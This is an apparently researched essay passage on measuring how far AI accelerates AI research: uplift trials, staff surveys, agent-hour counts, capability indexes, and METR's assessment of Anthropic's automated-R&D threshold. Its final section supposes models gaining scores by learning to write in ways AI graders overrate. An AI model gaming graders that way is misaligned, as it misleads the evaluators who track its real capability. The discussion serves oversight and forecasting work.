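The two figures are reasonably consistent. By his conversion, speeding up progress 1.5 times takes a labour acceleration of about 2.7 times, so an AI that helps only with typical work will meet the labour condition first. The progress condition matters only for an AI that speeds up progress in some other way, such as by mass-producing environments.

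But the two readings of the progress condition lead to different problems. If the speed-up must be due to AI, someone has to estimate how fast progress would have been without it, which raises the reader's original objection again. In the invented formula, a company with normal staff makes progress about 2 times faster at r = 0.8, and 3.2 times faster at r = 0, than it would with only a tenth of the AI work. Either speed-up is enough to pass. This is partly because the formula gives data and grading half the weight. But if AI help was indispensable to the first reasoning models, the chat models that provided it would meet the condition on any weighting.

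If the cause doesn't matter, the test becomes a comparison with past progress, and nobody has to imagine a company without AI. But the test then no longer rates an AI system, because a larger budget, a better chip or a new training method that people invented could also trigger it. Epoch AI finds that several measures of AI capability clearly accelerated around the arrival of reasoning models in 2024, mostly in areas such as programming and maths where answers are easy to check. If that acceleration exceeded 1.5 times, the models of the time would have reached the level even if they had done hardly any research.

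Greenblatt avoided measuring overall progress in his original post for a related reason. Overall progress depends on factors such as how much computing power limits research and how much progress comes from larger training runs, and people who agree about what an AI can do often disagree about these. He wanted levels for discussing misalignment, where an AI pursues aims its developers didn't intend, so he preferred to measure the AI's own abilities. The either-or version gives up part of this advantage to catch the mass-producer.

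Ignoring the cause of faster progress is easier to defend for someone deciding how much time is left to prepare, since faster progress leaves less time whatever its cause. Anthropic's July 2026 threshold, with its two comparison rates, takes a middle course. If AI graders became indispensable but progress stayed on its old trend, the threshold would not be met, because progress must also double its fastest past rate. An AI system that mass-produced environments would meet the threshold once its output doubled that rate, even if it did nothing that employees typically do, provided that Anthropic counts building environments as automated research or engineering.

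## Trials, surveys and activity counts of research speed-up

Greenblatt thought an uplift trial could in principle measure labour acceleration, at least for research engineers. METR has run two such trials with programmers, and during the second many of them no longer wanted to work without AI. AI companies have published evidence that is easier to collect, mainly employees' estimates and counts of what the companies' AI agents do. Nearly all of this evidence concerns work that people do or used to do, so the figures mostly leave out AI-made training data and AI grading.

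### Trials with and without AI

In METR's first trial, from February to June 2025, 16 open-source developers worked on 246 real tasks from mature software projects, which they had been contributing to for five years on average. METR randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. When they could use AI, the developers mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%.

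*The effect of AI tools on coding*, a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, reproduces the trial's abstract, which also gives people's estimates of AI's effect. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after finishing they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Economists had predicted a saving of 39% and machine-learning experts 38%. METR checked 20 features of the set-up that might have caused the slowdown and concluded that the design was unlikely to be the main reason. The tools are long out of date, but the 39-point gap between what the developers believed and what METR measured is still a reason to distrust people's own estimates.

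In August 2025 METR (2026) began a larger trial with 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, who brought more than 800 tasks from 143 projects. Developers described each task before finding out whether they could use AI on it. Returning developers took 18% less time with AI (about 1.22 times as fast), and new developers took 4% less (about 1.04 times as fast). Both confidence intervals run from a clear time saving to a 9% increase, so it is possible that AI made no difference in either group.

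METR considers these figures unreliable, mainly because some developers and tasks are missing from them. More developers than before declined to take part because they would have had to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% told METR they had held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made the problem worse.

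One developer admitted to avoiding tasks that would take 20 hours by hand but only two with AI. Suppose a developer has four tasks like that and six others that take 5 hours without AI and 4.8 hours with it. If they submit only the six to the trial, it will measure a saving of 4%. Over all ten tasks, AI cuts the work from 110 hours to 36.8, a threefold speed-up. METR thinks the problem affects a minority of developers and tasks, so the real bias is probably smaller than in this example, but the trial is likely to miss the heaviest users of AI. On the other hand, threefold would overstate the benefit if the developer would never have done the 20-hour tasks by hand.

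Some developers were also less likely to finish a task once they learned they couldn't use AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Others ran several agents and did something else while waiting, so they found it hard to report how long each task took.

Comparing work done with and without AI is therefore becoming impractical even for ordinary programming. This dependence is weaker than the one in the reader's objection to Greenblatt, where a company without AI couldn't train the model. These developers could work without AI but, at $50 an hour, many didn't want to. METR thinks that shorter, more intensive trials and perhaps higher pay would help. It could also assign each developer to work entirely with or entirely without AI, which would stop people withholding individual tasks from the trial but would probably make more of them refuse to take part.

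Trials in other fields have similar trouble. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 people who had run uplift studies on subjects from biosecurity to education. They note that AI is now part of so many everyday tools that it's hard to define a group without it or to keep that group from using it. Models can also change partway through a study. A trial could let the comparison group use only the models available at a fixed date, as Greenblatt's definition implies, but developers used to newer agents might object to that almost as much as to working without AI.

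Even with full compliance, a trial would largely miss the effects of AI-made data and AI grading. If an AI company ran one on its own engineers, somebody might submit the task of building an RL environment, and the trial would record the hours saved on that one environment but not the benefit of having 10,000 of them. Nobody would submit the job of grading 16 million answers. The AI graders in the company's training runs would also be helping the engineers in both groups.

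METR (2026) also estimated time savings without a comparison group. It collected 5,305 transcripts of seven METR staff using the coding agent Claude Code in January 2026. An AI judge estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for each task without AI, and METR compared this with the time people actually spent. The estimated savings ranged from about 1.5x to 13x, which METR calls a soft upper bound on the true gain. People choose which tasks to give an agent, so the transcripts favour tasks that agents do well. The no-AI times are also an AI system's estimates rather than measurements.

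### Asking the staff

Anthropic's employees have reported rapidly growing productivity gains. In an early survey, Anthropic found that staff used Claude in 60% of their work and felt about 50% more productive. By March 2026, according to The Decoder, the median estimate among 130 employees was that Mythos Preview, then a new model, let them produce four times as much. Anthropic thought the true figure was a bit lower.

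Anthropic staff reported a speed-up of about 12x in October 2026, according to informal Slack polls and interviews that METR used in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The Indian Express describes 12x as the average for users of Anthropic's most capable internal model, double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) instead gives it as "up to" 12 times. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and because faster individuals don't make the whole company faster by the same factor.

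The question is also getting harder to answer. An employee who answers "12 times" has to imagine doing this month's work without AI, and some employees have not written code by hand for months. The estimate may have doubled because the models improved, or partly because employees have a vaguer idea of how long the work used to take.

METR had already criticized an Anthropic staff survey in its review of the company's February 2026 risk report, which argued that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of automating research. METR objected to the survey's small sample, coarse answer options and framing of the questions. It also cited its earlier research showing how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed with the report's conclusion about risk, but based on other evidence. Small samples remained a problem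 with the next model, Mythos Preview. Anthropic asked 18 people whether it could replace an entry-level researcher after three months of work on its set-up. Four said yes, and one more yes would have raised the share from 22% to 28%.

In a survey published in May 2026, METR (2026) asked technical workers how AI affected both the speed and the value of their work. The median respondent reported working 3 times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the question. Speed and value can differ because people use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped. Asked the same question about different dates, respondents put the gain in value at 1.3x for March 2025 and 2x for March 2026, and expected 2.5x for March 2027. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew about the first trial.

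Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* suggests surveying employees who understand exactly what each notion of uplift means and are interested in AI forecasting. Ideally, a third party would run the survey the same way at every company. Such a survey would reduce confusion between speed, value and company-wide progress, though respondents would still have to imagine working without AI.

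Asking better questions about each person's work would still miss most AI-made data. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, a GovAI paper, that surveys can miss gains on tasks researchers no longer see as part of their job. An engineer who last compared chatbot answers in 2022 is unlikely to mention that task when asked how AI helps today. The paper's suggested survey categories include coding, running experiments, reading the literature and reviewing AI output, but not making training data. A staff survey also leaves out the outside contractors who did much of that work.

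### Counting agents' hours

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research organization was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. An agent-workday is eight hours of an AI agent's running time, so one agent running day and night for each researcher would come to three. The figure therefore describes much less than three extra colleagues per person. Until June 2026, the agents' total running time was less than the staff's total working time.

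At the prices OpenAI charges customers, the median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day, and the top tenth used more than $7,000. "Researcher" here means anyone in the research organization, including managers and people who build infrastructure.

Converting 3.1 into a speed-up requires knowing how much an hour of agent time is worth. If it is worth a tenth of a researcher's hour, the agents add the equivalent of 31% more staff, and if it is worth half, they add 155%. Both figures are gains in the number of workers, whereas labour acceleration means the same workers running faster. That is worth more because many research tasks can't start until others finish.

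OpenAI also estimated how often its agents succeeded, using an AI classifier on tasks whose outcome it could determine. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but people still had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. The number of experiments per active experimenter was the highest since tracking began in January 2025, although the company's computing power had also grown a lot. OpenAI expects overall progress to speed up less than these counts have risen, partly because work that AI can't do will take up more of researchers' time.

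The figures include the running time of coding agents, such as an agent that writes a program to generate practice problems. They presumably don't include the program's calls to another model or an AI grader that scores answers during a training run.

### From lines of code to research speed

Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors each merged eight times as much code per day, on average, as in 2021 to 2024. The company warned that this is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, argues that the figure still implies a speed-up of more than 2x for Anthropic's researchers, though he notes that others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

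His simplest model is

uplift = M^β,

where M is the growth in code output and β is the share of their time that researchers spent coding before AI. With M = 8 and β = 0.5, the uplift is √8, or about 2.8. Uplift here means the same as labour acceleration. The model assumes that AI doesn't help at all with the other half of the job.

Kwa then adds a number σ that measures how easily extra code and other research work can replace each other, using the same kind of formula as the earlier invented example with staff work and AI data. At σ = 1 the formula reduces to the simple model, and lower values mean researchers need both.

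| σ | Speed-up per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 114x | 3.5% | 2.56x |
| 0.5 | 23.3x | 17% | 2.75x |
| 1 | 8x | 50% | 2.83x |
| 2 | 4.8x | 83% | 2.91x |
| 3 | 4.2x | 95% | 3.07x |

The uplift hardly changes because the eightfold growth in code rules out most combinations of σ and coding speed-up. If code is of little use without other work, researchers would move time out of coding as it got faster, so code output could have grown eightfold only if each hour of coding had become about 23 times as productive. The uplift would then come from the time freed for everything else. If code can easily replace other work, researchers would spend most of their time coding, and a speed-up of less than five would be enough for eightfold growth. At σ = 0, where neither is any use without the other, code output could at most have doubled.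 Kwa considers values of σ below 0.5 implausible, since Anthropic's staff probably still spend more than 17% of their time on code.

The result is much more sensitive to β. In the simple model, the uplift falls below 2x if coding took up less than a third of researchers' time before AI. Kwa's 50% is roughly the middle of the range that people told him seemed reasonable.

The eightfold growth in Anthropic's code may also overstate the growth in useful work. AI may help more with unimportant code than with important code, and when Kwa allows for this, the uplift drops to between 2.3x and 2.7x. AI also tends to write longer programs. In METR's first trial, ten developers added between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when they could use AI. Dividing the eightfold growth by a middle value of 1.83 gives 4.4-fold growth and an uplift of about 1.8x to 2.1x. Kwa doubts that length explains much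 of the recent growth, because AI was already writing most of the code in late 2025, when output was 2.5 times the old level, and output still rose to 8 times the old level in mid-2026.

People also use AI to write code they would never have written by hand, such as a web page for watching an agent work. If AI code is 1.5 times as long as human code and half of it has little value, the eightfold growth shrinks to about 2.7-fold and the simple model gives 1.6x. The eightfold figure also covers everyone who merges code at Anthropic, so some of the growth could come from work on products instead of research. Kwa's central estimate of about 2.5x is reasonable given his assumptions, but outsiders can't check the most important ones.

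Kwa also compares his result with Anthropic's statement in April 2026 that AI was "well short" of doubling the company's overall pace of progress. He uses a formula from Greenblatt in which research speeds up by the labour acceleration raised to the power of 0.55, with computing power unchanged. A labour uplift of 2.83x gives a research speed-up of 1.77x, and doubling the speed of research takes an uplift of about 3.5x. The 12x uplift that staff reported in October would give 3.9x, whereas METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. Either the staff overestimated their gains or the formula is wrong at such high speeds. Under Greenblatt's rougher square-root rule, with software as two fifths of progress, a 12x uplift gives an overall speed-up of almost exactly 2x.

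Kwa's method cannot measure the value of most AI grading, because it calculates the value of AI's output from how people divide their time. Nobody spent time grading millions of practice answers before AI, so β for that work is zero and the uplift is 1x however much grading AI does. If grading is instead counted as part of a broader job, such as making and checking training data, the uplift depends on how much of researchers' time that job used to take. If it took 5% and AI has increased the output a thousandfold, the uplift is 1,000^0.05, or about 1.4x.

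### Comparing people and agents by budget

METR has proposed measuring an agent's expenditure horizon, the budget at which the agent and human experts would improve something by the same amount. Agents usually do better than people below that budget and worse above it. The measure doesn't require a company without AI for comparison or an estimate of how people would work without AI.

METR tested the idea on the NanoGPT speedrun, an open contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. It interviewed two frequent contributors and estimated that each further 1% of speed takes about 16 hours of skilled work, or roughly $2,500. It then ran several AI agents on a March 2026 record of about 86 seconds and counted the cost of the AI and the computing for experiments. If an agent's improvements stall at 1.2%, for example, its horizon is at most $3,000, because people could make the same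 improvement for that amount.

After spending more than $10,000, METR estimated horizons of between $0 and $3,000. When it retested the final programs from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, their gains turned out to be noise. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real improvements, but METR thought only about 70% of the best models' changes were good enough to adopt. Experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost in most runs, and a better set-up would probably make them cheaper. These improvements are small compared with what people have spent on the contest overall, though the test did not measure people and agents working together. Some recent contributors to the contest also had AI help, so the human cost is not quite a no-AI baseline.

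The measure requires a single score that is easy to check, and it works best when progress is fairly steady. In principle it could cover training data. A company could give an agent and a team of engineers equal, separate budgets to build RL environments, train a model on each set, and compare the results.

The expenditure horizon would be harder to apply to grading. AI comparisons are so much cheaper than human ones that, wherever the AI's judgments are as good, it is ahead at every budget. The curves then never cross, so there is no expenditure horizon. METR expects the same to happen eventually for research as a whole, and would then measure how much improvement each extra dollar of AI work produces.

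### GovAI's metrics

Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics that companies could track over time. Four of them could partly reveal AI's role in making data without a comparison to a company that has no AI.

The clearest example is the share of research spending that goes to computing. Suppose a company spends $300 million on computing, $200 million on research staff and $100 million on labelling contractors, so the share is 50%. If AI takes over $80 million of the contractors' work for $1 million of computing, the share rises to 58%. The company's accounts would show the change even if no employee noticed it. However, spending another $110 million on larger training runs instead would also raise the share to 58%, and according to the paper, changes in chip prices would affect it too.

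Another metric breaks down computing power by use, including pretraining, post-training, experiments, and internal use of AI such as coding agents. AI graders that run during RL could count as either post-training or internal use, so companies' figures won't be comparable if they classify these graders differently. A third metric tracks how researchers spend their time, using software that classifies what is on their screens. The paper says synthetic data is increasingly important to AI research, but its example list of activities for this software doesn't include making data.

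The paper also suggests measuring how much the computing needed to reach a given level of performance falls each year. AI-made data counts if it makes training more efficient, but Chan and colleagues note that the measure can't separate better data from better algorithms or larger training runs. They also warn that most research work could be automated without progress becoming much faster, because research could still be held back by one task that only people can do.

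### What a fuller count would include

Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) does include data work in its list of research tasks. O\*NET is a database of the tasks in about 1,000 American occupations, and Epoch AI found its entry for computer scientists too vague for this purpose. The new list has more than 60 tasks in six categories: deciding what to work on, designing, building (datasets as well as code), running, analysing and communicating. Epoch AI rates each task from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI does the task with little or no human involvement.

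OpenAI has already used these categories to sort its coding agents' output. Every category grew between January and August 2026. Research and infrastructure code was the largest category in January, and high-level planning was still a tiny share in August. A fuller count would also include the output of models that training programs call directly to write problems and solutions or to grade answers.

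It would also need a unit. For example, a training run might have 16 million answers to grade, and an AI grader might need ten seconds for each.

| Way of counting the grading | Eight-hour workdays |
|---|---|
| Running time of the AI grader | 5,600 |
| People grading every answer, at five minutes each | 167,000 |
| People making 66,000 comparisons to train a reward model, at ten minutes each | 1,400 |

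*The ten seconds are an assumption. The human times are those used earlier for the cost of replacing AI graders.*

An organization of 1,000 researchers at OpenAI's rate of agent use would get through 5,600 agent-workdays in less than two days, so grading would be a very small part of the count if measured by running time. It would be the largest item if measured by the time people would take to grade every answer. If a reward model works just as well, the last row is the right one to use.

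Epoch AI's ratings don't settle this, because they describe how much of a task AI does, not how much work gets done. AI could get a 4 for building environments whether it built a thousand or a million. Epoch AI acknowledges that future AI systems might make progress in ways that don't resemble human research. A list based on people's work would miss that progress, and AI already does work of this kind when it grades millions of practice answers.

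## Present rates of progress compared with past rates

Evaluators can measure how fast a company's finished models are improving now and divide that by how fast they improved in an earlier period. If an index of test scores used to rise 12 points a year and now rises 24, the ratio is 2. Better training data raises the ratio whether a person or a model wrote it. With this method, evaluators don't need to make a comparison with research done without AI or list everything AI does.

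Working out AI's part in the result takes another step, because

ratio = (A now ÷ A then) × change from everything else,

where A is how many times faster progress is with AI than without it. If A was 1.5 in the earlier period and is 3 now, and nothing else changed, the ratio is 2, although AI makes progress three times as fast. METR used this method in its November 2026 assessment of Anthropic.

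### Turning test scores into a rate

A single test can't track progress for long, because models eventually get nearly everything right. Epoch AI therefore combines many tests into its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), using a statistical method called item response theory. In its simplest form, the method gives each model an ability θ and each test a difficulty b, and expects a score of

1 ÷ (1 + e^(b − θ)).

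A model whose ability equals the test's difficulty should score 50%. One more unit of ability gives 73%, two give 88% and three give 95%, so going from 88% to 95% counts as much as going from 50% to 73%. Models don't need to have taken all the same tests to be compared, as long as enough tests overlap.

Anthropic has its own version of the ECI, called the AECI. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, it combines Epoch AI's public data with results from Anthropic's tests, and covers about 300 models and hundreds of tests, most of them internal. The overlap is small, so the two indexes' scores aren't directly comparable. To look for acceleration, Anthropic fits one straight line to the earlier scores over time and another to the recent scores, then divides the recent slope by the earlier one.

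The ratio of the present rate of progress to the past rate depends on where the old trend line stops and the new one starts. Suppose a company's models had been gaining one point a month, and its next three models score 100 in month 0, 103.5 in month 3 and 110 in month 5. Starting the new line at month 0 gives 10 points in five months, twice the old rate. Starting it at month 3 gives 6.5 points in two months, 3.25 times the old rate. *Over eight months of progress in two* describes this problem with Claude Mythos Preview, where the ratio was 1.86 if the new line started at Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.28 if it started at Opus 4.6, the next model.

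Anthropic put Mythos Preview about 5.8 points above the earlier trend of 13.6 points a year, or about five months ahead of it. Anthropic's next release, Opus 4.7, was only one point above the trend, but this didn't lower the ratio because the calculation uses only models that set a new record.

The scores are also uncertain. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, scored 154 on the public index, with a range of 151.5 to 158.4. Epoch AI puts recent gains at about 15 points a year, so that range covers more than five months of progress. Establishing a change in the rate of progress requires scores from several models.

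### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR worked with Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published its findings on 5 November. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI building better AI) quotes METR's list of what it could see. The list includes test scores for unreleased models, with sample tasks and rubric answers; computing power by type of training; headcount; AI agents' spending; and past gains in the efficiency of pretraining, RL and data use. METR also interviewed about 15 key staff. In a few cases Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive.

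METR had reasons to expect little acceleration, because research usually gets harder as the easy ideas run out and much of AI progress comes from larger training runs. According to thezvi, Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15x to 1.3x for 2026.

METR found that scores on Anthropic's index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic therefore made about two years of progress, at the old rate, in one year. The company's own figure for its Haiku 5.5 model was 1.7 times. Infobae reports that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic hasn't released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three of these, whose training runs finished in July, August to September, and September to October.

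METR based its broader conclusion on judgment as well as the index. Most of the staff on the project thought Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3x or 3x, and some of the team disagreed with the conclusion.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI use accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, but stressed that this estimate was very uncertain and thought other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025. Staff told METR that AI mostly assisted researchers and rarely contributed entirely on its own, though METR saw signs that this would soon change. It found no clear evidence that a shortage of ideas, computing power or data would stop progress over the next 12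 months, but its view of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times during the project.

METR says its estimate could be too high because the index favours tasks with checkable answers, because causes other than AI contributed more than METR thought, or because Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 was unusually slow. It says the estimate could also be too low because some growth rates have risen again recently, because AI is taking over more research tasks, or because the index has sometimes grown more slowly than AI's effects in the real world.

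Outsiders can check little of this. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages and says Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose which ones relied on the missing evidence. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the cuts in a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. He also said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

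In its summary, METR attributes most of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI "to do R&D", but doesn't specify whether that includes AI-written training data or AI graders in training runs. If METR counted only help to researchers, AI's full share could be above 80%. If it also counted training data and graders, the 80% combines two very different kinds of help, and the public can't tell how much came from each.

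### Where Anthropic's threshold stands

Anthropic's policy sets its threshold at a doubling of the rate of progress. In August 2026 the company said publicly that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that a private version of the document was less definite. Its central estimate was just under 2, which Anthropic thought more likely to be too high than too low, though it found it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative to the public than "less than two".

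In its separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed little catastrophic risk, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. After reading the assessment and Anthropic's policy, Ajeya Cotra of METR thought Anthropic appeared to have already crossed it.

Anthropic announced on 10 November, in a filing for its stock-market listing, that it had met the threshold. It relied on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, and did not claim that current models had already doubled the rate. This was sensible because the measurements are imprecise. With an interval from 1.5 to 2.8, nobody can tell 1.97 from 2.03, and by the time there were enough new models to settle the matter, the acceleration would be well under way.

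### Google DeepMind and the public models

In October 2026, by contrast, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, according to Decrypt, although AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. One recent model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organizational investment. In late November, however, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains.

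The two companies' results are hard to compare because each used its own index and comparison period. If AI was already helping Google DeepMind a great deal at the start of its comparison period, a steady rate of progress would be compatible with a large AI contribution throughout.

The main acceleration in Epoch AI's public index, which includes models from many companies, came earlier. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* estimates progress at about 8 points a year before April 2024 and 15 points a year afterwards, which is 1.9 times as fast. The speed-up roughly coincided with developers' growing use of RL. Epoch AI warns that its estimates from before 2023 are unreliable, so the old rate is less certain than the new one.

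The size of the speed-up depends on the measure. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* notes that growth in METR's time horizon, the length of task that AI can complete with a 50% success rate, accelerated by only 40%, starting in October 2024. Equal steps on one scale may not be equal on another, so progress that is "twice as fast" on Anthropic's index might not be twice as fast on a different one.

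In April 2026 Epoch AI tested four measures for acceleration and found it in three. The exception was WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning problems on which a model has five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools. A single straight line fitted the WeirdML results best. Epoch AI suggests that companies haven't aimed their recent RL at tasks with such tight limits, so models may have improved more slowly on them. It also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, which makes a change of slope hard to detect.

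If Epoch AI's explanation is right, the index rises fastest where developers have built the most RL environments. AI that mass-produces environments would then speed up measured progress mainly on tasks like those in the environments it built.

### AI help in the comparison years

AI was already helping during METR's comparison period, from March 2024 to October 2025. Anthropic had used AI to compare answers since 2022, and R1 and K2, both from 2025, learned from AI judgments or AI-made data. METR divides by the rate from that period, which cancels out whatever AI was already contributing.

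As an extreme case with invented numbers, suppose a company's progress is 12 × √(L × D) index points a year, where L is staff work and D is AI's data and grading work. This is the earlier formula with r = 0. Without AI, D is zero, so the company makes no progress.

| What changed between the two periods | Progress then | Progress now | Ratio | Progress now without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 12 | 12 | 1 | 0 |
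| AI does four times as much | 12 | 24 | 2 | 0 |
| Staff do four times as much | 12 | 24 | 2 | 0 |

In the top row, AI is indispensable in both periods, but the ratio is 1, so an evaluator who saw only the ratio might conclude that AI made no difference. The ratio is 2 in the other two rows, whether AI or the staff caused the change.

METR's 80% estimate is an attempt to distinguish those two rows. A ratio of 1.9 means that the rate of progress has risen by 0.9 times the old rate. If AI caused 80% of that increase (0.72), progress would have reached 1.18 times the old rate without it. AI's contribution has therefore grown by a factor of 1.9 ÷ 1.18, or about 1.6. This is less than a doubling, but it includes only growth since the comparison period. If AI already made progress 1.24 times as fast in that period, its total effect is now 2x. The table repeats the calculation for the ends of the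 range METR considered plausible.

| Ratio of present to past progress | Ratio if AI's contribution hadn't grown | Growth in AI's contribution | Earlier AI speed-up needed for a total of 2x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.06 | 1.2x | 1.6x |
| 1.9 | 1.18 | 1.6x | 1.2x |
| 3 | 1.4 | 2.1x | None |

*The calculation assumes that AI accounts for 80% of the gain in each case.*

The comparison period also matters for Anthropic's threshold, because progress must be at least twice the fastest past rate achieved without significant AI contributions. If 2024 to 2025 qualifies, the ratio is about 1.9. If AI-made data and AI grading were already significant contributions then, Anthropic would have to use an earlier and probably slower period. Epoch AI's index rose about half as fast before April 2024, and multiplying its 1.9-fold speed-up by METR's gives a ratio of roughly 3.6, far above the threshold.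 This figure is rough because the two indexes differ and Anthropic's own models may not have followed the industry's trend. Still, deciding whether AI graders count as significant contributions could change the ratio by more than METR's stated uncertainty about its index.

### Computing power, staff and money

Companies have also spent more on nearly everything since 2024, but steady growth in computing power doesn't raise the ratio by itself. If a company uses four times as much computing power every year and each fourfold increase adds about the same number of points, the index rises in a straight line. The line gets steeper only if computing power grows faster or each fourfold increase adds more points.

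The total can hide a change in how the company uses its computing power, though. Popst, a commenter on the AI Alignment Forum, suggests that the acceleration may be temporary, because companies are scaling up expensive new methods from a very low starting point. Suppose pretraining uses 100 units of computing power and RL uses 1. Two tenfold increases in RL raise the total from 101 to 110 and then to 200, which a growing company can easily supply. A third would raise it to 1,100. RL could then grow only as fast as the total, and any acceleration it had caused would fade.

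Popst also points out that the public index sped up at least 18 months before AI coding tools gave researchers much help. He doubts that any researcher at an AI lab worked faster because of AI before models such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5-Codex. If he is right, something other than coding help caused the 2024 acceleration, and it could also have caused some of the later acceleration.

His argument leaves out AI-made data and AI grading, which developers were already using by then. The first reasoning models may have improved partly because chat models wrote their examples or judged their answers, even if researchers themselves worked no faster. But R1-Zero's success in maths suggests that much of the gain came from RL with code-checked answers. METR's finding about training compute also counts against Popst's explanation for Anthropic since October 2025, because METR could see how much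 compute the company used for each type of training. Still, METR believes other causes mattered in late 2025, so Popst's explanation could be partly right.

Faster revenue growth can be just as hard to interpret. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, found that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing 3- to 4-fold a year and Anthropic about 10-fold. Anthropic's rising share of the total would have increased the combined growth rate even if neither company's own growth had sped up.

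For example, if one company starts with revenue of 90 and grows 3.5-fold a year, while another starts with 10 and grows 10-fold, their combined revenue grows 4.2-fold in the first year, 5.1-fold in the second and 6.6-fold in the third, even though neither company's growth rate changes. An index of the best model from any company can show the same effect, since its slope rises when a fast-improving company overtakes a slow one. METR's assessment avoids this problem because it follows one company.

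More revenue also lets a company hire staff, run more experiments and buy more human-made environments, all of which count in the ratio. METR had Anthropic's headcount figures and records of which staff had contributed to which advances. How it used them to reach 80% isn't public, so outsiders can't test that step.

### When language models grade the tests

Tests with checkable answers are the easiest to put into an index, but a passing answer may still be poor work. METR reported in its *Notes* in March 2026 that project maintainers would not accept roughly half of the fixes by recent AI agents that passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified. If the share had always been half, it would make little difference to the ratio of present to past rates of progress. If agents have improved faster at passing tests than at writing acceptable code, the index exaggerates the acceleration.

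Test-makers often use a language model to grade open-ended answers, as on AlpacaEval and ArenaHard. Anthropic's internal index may include such tests too, since the sample tasks METR saw came with rubric answers. Large indexes would be much more expensive without AI graders. HealthBench has 48,562 criteria, and at 25 seconds each, people would need about 340 hours to check one model's answers. Checking HealthBench answers from all 300 models on Anthropic's index would take about 50 person-years.

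A constant bias in the grader mostly cancels out when one rate is divided by another, but a growing bias doesn't. Suppose models really improve by 10 points a year in both periods. In the earlier period, they also gain 2 points a year by learning to write in ways that AI graders overrate. In the later period, companies use more AI graders in training, and this gain rises to 8 points a year. The measured rate goes from 12 to 18 points a year, a ratio of 1.5, although real progress hasn't accelerated. A similar effect may have raised R1's score on ArenaHard, since R1's training resembled the test.

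Weak graders can also hide an acceleration. A grader that can't assess the best answers may give them the same mark as good ones, so the measured rate of progress falls as models approach the grader's limit. A stronger grader would separate these answers, but switching to it could also produce a sudden jump in scores. To keep the two periods comparable, the evaluator would have to regrade the old models' saved answers with the new grader, and have people check samples from both periods to see whether the grader's errors had changed.
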